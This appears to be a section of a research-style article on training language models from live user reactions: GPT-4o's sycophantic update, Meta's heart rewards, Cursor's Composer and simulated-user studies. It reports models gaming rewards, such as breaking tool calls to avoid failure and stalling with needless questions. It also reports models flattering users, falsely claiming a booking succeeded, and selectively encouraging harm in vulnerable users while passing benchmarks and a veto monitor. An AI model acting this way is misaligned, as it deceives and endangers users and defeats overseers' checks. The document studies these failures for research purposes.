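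For contested values, there may be no later event to score raters against. When raters disagree about whether an answer on abortion is fair, customers' reactions only add more opinions. The outcome-based methods don't need a correct answer, but they still assume that each labeler has a stable preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that labelers often have none, particularly on questions of value, and make up an answer from cues in the question. In their analysis of two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Incentives for honesty don't help when a labeler has no settled opinion to report. Checking for consistency is only a partial test, because a rater who lies according to a plan can be perfectly consistent.

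Economists have methods for paying people to report honestly when nobody can verify the answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to Bayesian truth serum and output agreement, which score a report by comparing it with other people's reports. But paying for agreement can also reward raters for coordinating on a false answer, much as Hao and Duan's labelers could settle on any number under the median rule.

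*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to check raters without comparing them to one another. The provider shows each user answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model's answers. This should catch careless users but is weaker against strategic ones, who can earn a high weight by choosing the better answer on ordinary questions, then use that weight to gain influence on the few topics they care about.

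## Models trained on user reactions: ChatGPT, Meta AI and Cursor

Several companies now train models on how users react to an assistant's answers, whether they tap a thumb or a heart or just type their next message. Most of these users are not trying to gain influence. The companies don't describe these systems as minimising regret, so matching each failure to an assumption of the theory is a matter of interpretation.

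### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model, rolled out on 24 and 25 April, flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. The next day it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

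Before launch, OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model based on the favourable results and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a weak check because it partly measured the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings among the metrics it uses in such tests, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If flattery earns more thumbs-up, a model trained to earn them will also score better in a test that counts them.

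Besides adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, OpenAI's update changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how harmless-looking changes can add up. The main reward is 1.0 for an accurate answer and 0.8 for a flattering one, while the thumbs reward is 0.5 for the accurate answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. The reference policy gives both answers equally often, and the KL penalty is β = 0.05.

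| Weight on the thumbs reward | Share of flattering answers at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 17% |
| 0.4 | 69% |

The first increase of 0.2 leaves accurate answers well ahead. A second increase of the same size puts flattery in front.

Of Hedge's five assumptions, the one that failed was that the observed loss is the loss that matters. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, hints at another failure. It says the company relied too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. After a month of flattery, someone may rate a frank answer more harshly than before, in which case the model has changed its raters. OpenAI published no measurement of such an effect.

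### Why a constant bias makes a corruption bound empty

The bound of reported regret plus 2C is of little help when the false feedback comes from users' fondness for flattery. Users who overrate flattery do so in every round, so the corruption budget C keeps growing. C stays small only if the errors stop or become rare, as they do when an attacker with a few fake accounts runs out of votes.

Suppose an accurate style has a true loss of 0.30 and a flattering one 0.35, but users report 0.25 for the flattering style. The error is 0.1 per round, so C is 1,000 after 10,000 rounds and 100,000 after a million. The 2C term allows a true regret of 0.2 per round, and more data doesn't reduce it. With an error of 0.5 per round, 2C equals T, so the bound only rules out a regret above 1 per round.

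A cleverer algorithm wouldn't solve the problem, because the bias can't be detected from the ratings alone. Suppose instead that users are right and the flattering style actually has a loss of 0.25. The learner receives the same ratings as in the case above, so it makes the same choices. If it shows the flattering style in a fraction f of 10,000 rounds, its true regret is 500f in the first case and 500(1 − f) in the second, so it is at least 250 in one of them. To tell the cases apart, the provider needs information from outside the ratings, such as a factual check or an expert's opinion.

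The KL-penalised optimum can turn a slight bias into a large change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Let p be the probability that the reference policy agrees with the user. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing answers, where r is the learned reward, and $m_0$ the same average over the answers that correct the user. Optimising the reward changes the probability of agreement by

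$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}.$$

For example, suppose the reference policy agrees 20% of the time, and biased ratings give every agreeing answer a reward of 0.6 and every correction 0.5. The optimal policy then agrees 40% of the time at β = 0.1, 65% at β = 0.05 and 97% at β = 0.02. If the reference policy agreed only 0.1% of the time, the optimal policy would agree 0.7% of the time at β = 0.05. A model that rarely agrees with false beliefs before this training is therefore much safer to train on biased ratings.

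Since $m_1$ and $m_0$ are averages of exponentials, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can dominate them. Sycophancy can then rise under a weak KL penalty even if corrections have the higher reward on average. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that this shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, and derive the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising. To apply it, a developer has to detect when an answer agrees with a false belief, which thumbs ratings don't show.

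### Hearts on Meta AI

Meta published a more detailed experiment with live users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a user would give a heart to an answer from the Meta AI chatbot. Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers chose hearts because people who gave them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week, though this correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people stay.

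The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts Meta observed in live tests. The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety and a varying weight on predicted hearts. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

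| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts for both weights. The percentages in the second column are relative to a very low base of about 1,000 hearts per million answers before the change. The rate rose to about 1,097 at the lower weight and about 1,280 at the higher one. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from about 1% to 19%. This interval may be too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although Meta assigned whole users to each version and one user can send many prompts.

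At the higher weight, the model sometimes said an affectionate goodbye for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, the model answered nearly every message with a farewell. Users often give a heart to close a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

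The goodbyes probably explain little of the gain in hearts. The share of answers with a goodbye rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, which is about 21,000 more goodbyes per million answers. If each goodbye raised the chance of a heart from 0.1% to 0.2%, the extra goodbyes would account for about 21 of the 280 additional hearts. Han and colleagues report that the most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and that hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

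As with GPT-4o, the rating differed from the loss that mattered. The reward model predicted hearts accurately, but it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and sometimes penalised justified refusals, problems that predicting hearts more accurately would not have fixed.

Meta also couldn't observe the loss for many answers. Its training data counted every answer without a heart as a negative example, whether the user disliked it, was satisfied with it or never used hearts. Exp3 corrects for unseen losses with importance weighting, but that can't work here because Meta doesn't know the probability that a given user will react, and that probability depends on the answer.

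Han and colleagues recommend keeping the weight on hearts low. For future work, they suggest rewarding hearts only when the answer also scores well on helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores. The model could then still be rewarded for saying goodbye at the natural end of a conversation, but not in reply to a question.

### Attempts that didn't count at Cursor

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept or ignore. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model does best by showing nothing whenever p is below 25%.

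The zero is deliberate here because an unwanted suggestion interrupts the programmer. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, accepted suggestions rose by about 1%, with fewer interruptions.

Composer, Cursor's model for longer coding tasks, can read files, run commands and edit code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a loop of about five hours that collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and deploys it. *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL*, a news item, dates the post to 26 March 2026. In A/B tests, edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response delays fell by 10.3%.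 The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

Two of the rewards were accidentally zero in some cases. The first involved tool calls, the commands the model sends to read a file or run a program. Cursor discarded examples with invalid calls from training, so Composer never received a negative reward for them. It then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

To see why, suppose success earns +1 and failure −1, and the model would succeed at a hard task with probability 0.4. Trying has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which is worse than the 0 it would get for a broken call. Now suppose half of all tasks are hard, and the model succeeds at the easy ones 90% of the time.

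| What the model does on hard tasks | Average reward | Success rate in the training data | Tasks it actually completes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries | 0.30 | 65% | 65% |
| Breaks the call | 0.40 | 90% | 45% |

The success rate calculated from the training data alone would rise from 65% to 90%, even though users got less of their work done.

The incentive can be even stronger if the training method first subtracts the average reward of all recorded attempts. Discarding an attempt then has the same effect as giving it the average score, which is 0.30 when the model always tries. Breaking the call is therefore more rewarding than trying whenever the chance of success is below 65%. Once the model breaks every hard call, the remaining attempts average 0.80, and the cut-off rises to 90%. Methods that compare attempts only with others at the same task avoid this escalation. Cursor hasn't said which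 method it uses.

Cursor's case violated the assumption that the learner sees the loss of each action it takes. Importance weighting can't correct for this, because the learner had zero chance of seeing the loss of a broken call. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. In the example, this lowers the average reward for breaking the hard calls from 0.40 to −0.10, so attempting them properly is better whenever there is any chance of success.

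The second accidental zero was the score for not editing. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Some questions are useful, but the reward never made asking worse than editing. Jackson and colleagues noticed the decline in edits through monitoring and changed the reward. They say the rate of edits would otherwise have dropped steeply. The arithmetic is the same as for Tab, but a programmer who has asked Composer for an edit loses something when it doesn't make one, so zero is too high a score for not editing.

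Needless questions can have other causes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that was trained partly on tasks in which it had to ask a simulated user for missing information, and that then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations too. The questions became less frequent after its developers added two automatic graders, one of which penalised responses that asked for clarification instead of answering.

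Rewards for whole tasks also give little information about single mistakes. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor notes that one bad tool call among hundreds barely changes the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a hint at the faulty step, such as a list of the available tools, and sees how the model's probabilities change. It then trains the model towards the probabilities produced with the hint, for that step only.

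### Manipulation of simulated users

Earlier evidence of more serious harm comes from a simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. The researchers trained the model with KTO on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones, and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

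| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the behaviour |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error | To say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | The user's good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
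| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The researchers found similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy and politics settings, ratings measured the wrong loss. In the booking setting, users couldn't see the tool fail, so their ratings didn't reflect the true loss. In the advice setting, the model's advice affected what users did and therefore how they rated the rest of the conversation. Policy regret, which accounts for such reactions, would not remove the problem. If users who follow harmful advice give higher ratings afterwards, a policy of always encouraging them has the lowest total loss, and a learner with low policy regret must have nearly as low a loss.

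Most people probably wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging drug use. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version of the therapy setting in which only 2% of users were vulnerable, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The text before each conversation contained clues about the user's character. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the vulnerable users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

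Suppose a rating is 1 when the user likes the answer and 0 otherwise. Giving everyone sensible advice earns an average of 0.98, and giving everyone encouragement earns 0.02. A model that can tell the two groups apart earns 1, so training rewards it with an extra 0.02 for singling out the vulnerable users. Because these users are 2% of the total, the harm adds at most 0.02 to the average true loss, much as vote poisoning can overturn the result on one topic without much effect on total regret.

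Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did little to detect this. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same on them as the original model.

One of the two kinds of mitigation Williams and colleagues tried was mixing existing safety data into each round of training. Even when safety data made up 75% of the total, it didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much, but it improved the benchmark scores, which made the model look safer than it was.

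Second, they had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale and a version that kept the vetoed conversations as negative examples. The vetoes often reduced the harm, but none of the four was clearly best. In the booking setting, the veto stopped the trained model from falsely claiming success, but it learned to discourage users from booking, which was harder for GPT-4o-mini to detect. The remaining conversations had both pleased the user and passed the veto, so training favoured harmful behaviour that GPT-4o-mini missed.

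The study shows what this kind of training can produce but doesn't measure how often such results occur in real products. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, and they concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. Lengthening conversations to as many as ten steps didn't significantly increase the harm, a result they attribute to unstable training.

### Training on what users write

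A written reply contains more information than a thumb or heart reaction. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) classified user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 26.5% of the messages tried an earlier request again and included some feedback, while only 1.25% were praise. A system that learns only from praise therefore ignores most of what users say about its answers.

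Their method has a model rewrite its answer in response to the user's complaint, then trains it to prefer the rewrite. In a test on mathematics, simulated users pointed out which step was wrong without correcting it. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The researchers found that filtering the data was essential, and they discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original. They worked with recorded conversations and didn't update a live product.

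*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) does not use the rewrite. It compares the probabilities the model assigns to each word of its answer before and after reading the user's reply. If a user complains that they asked for only "yes" or "no", the words of a long explanation become less likely in hindsight, and training makes them less likely in future. This is useful when the user is right, but a user who wrongly disputes a correct answer could also make the correct words less likely, which would train the model to give in.

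*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can update an assistant while people are using it. A judge model scores each answer +1, −1 or 0 based on what happens next, such as the user's reply or an error message. It does this several times, and the majority score becomes the reward. If the reply also includes advice on how to improve the answer, the judge turns it into a hint for training.

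To test it, the researchers had a language model play a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher who shared one AI assistant. The AI assistant adapted to their preferences after about 10 sessions on average, compared with 14 when it used only the votes and 30 when it used only the hints. In a separate test with one user at a time, it took about 15 sessions to adapt, no better than the best method that only stored notes about the user.

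The preferences were all superficial. The student wanted homework answers without bold text or numbered lists, so they wouldn't look AI-written. The teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted warm phrases. A long, friendly comment that graded the homework wrongly would have counted as a success. The test shows that the system quickly learns what its users reward, but not whether the rewards match what matters.

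Shopping agents can learn from purchases, which are a more concrete signal. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) combines customers' remarks with records of whether they bought something. It is harder for an agent to get a purchase than a heart reaction through charm alone, but a purchase still doesn't show whether the customer was glad of it a month later.

### Whether live users expose cheating

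Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on live users gives a model more ways to raise its reward without doing better work, but they argue that live users also make such cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and complain when they can't, so each hack gets reported. This argument holds only if the reward captures what users want.

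Their own examples only partly support the argument. Cursor found and fixed both hacks. But while it was discarding examples with broken tool calls, users' complaints about those calls couldn't correct the model, and Cursor's staff discovered the fall in edits through monitoring.

In the GPT-4o case, live users did not expose the problem at first. Those in the A/B test seemed to like the new model, and users may enjoy flattery, unlike a broken tool call. The problem became clear within about three days of the full release. OpenAI says that user feedback was among the signals it was watching, so wide use did help to expose the behaviour, but only after the update was public. Cursor's schedule would allow about 14 further updates in three days, each trained on the same kind of ratings.

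Cursor's argument is stronger for coding than for personal advice because programmers can often see whether code works. But a programmer may keep an edit that contains a hidden security flaw, and the edit would count as a success. Most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour, before many such flaws are discovered.

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested how much a model's learning depends on users seeing the outcome. Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters worked on 30 tasks a day with simulated users. Each night, they trained on the attempts a judge had accepted. In an online shop, where the simulated user knew whether the purchase was right, models that learned from the true outcome improved from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week.

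Another group of models learned from a separate judge that read only the user's request and reaction. Of five runs with one version of this judge, two came close to the models trained on true outcomes, and three collapsed after the first night. In those three, the judge had misclassified between one and three polite farewells as approval, such as that of a shopper who thanked the assistant for trying and left without buying anything. After that, 96–100% of the examples these models learned from were failed attempts.

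By the 2C argument, three false ratings should add at most 6 units of regret, but Hedge and Exp3 use every rating they receive, while Kongsilp's models trained only on accepted attempts. Once a model had almost stopped buying, nearly all its attempts were failures, so any that the judge accepted by mistake reinforced its tendency not to buy.

A stricter judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With this judge, four of five runs scored 53 to 60 for two weeks, close to the models trained on true outcomes. But the judge accepted few lessons, and by day 60 the scores of those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22.

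Kongsilp then used the stricter judge in a customer-service test where customers saw only the conversation, not whether the assistant had changed their booking or order. The judge classified their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant. Performance collapsed after training on the judge's verdicts. Training on true outcomes also lowered the overall score, so the customers' mistaken thanks can't explain the whole decline.
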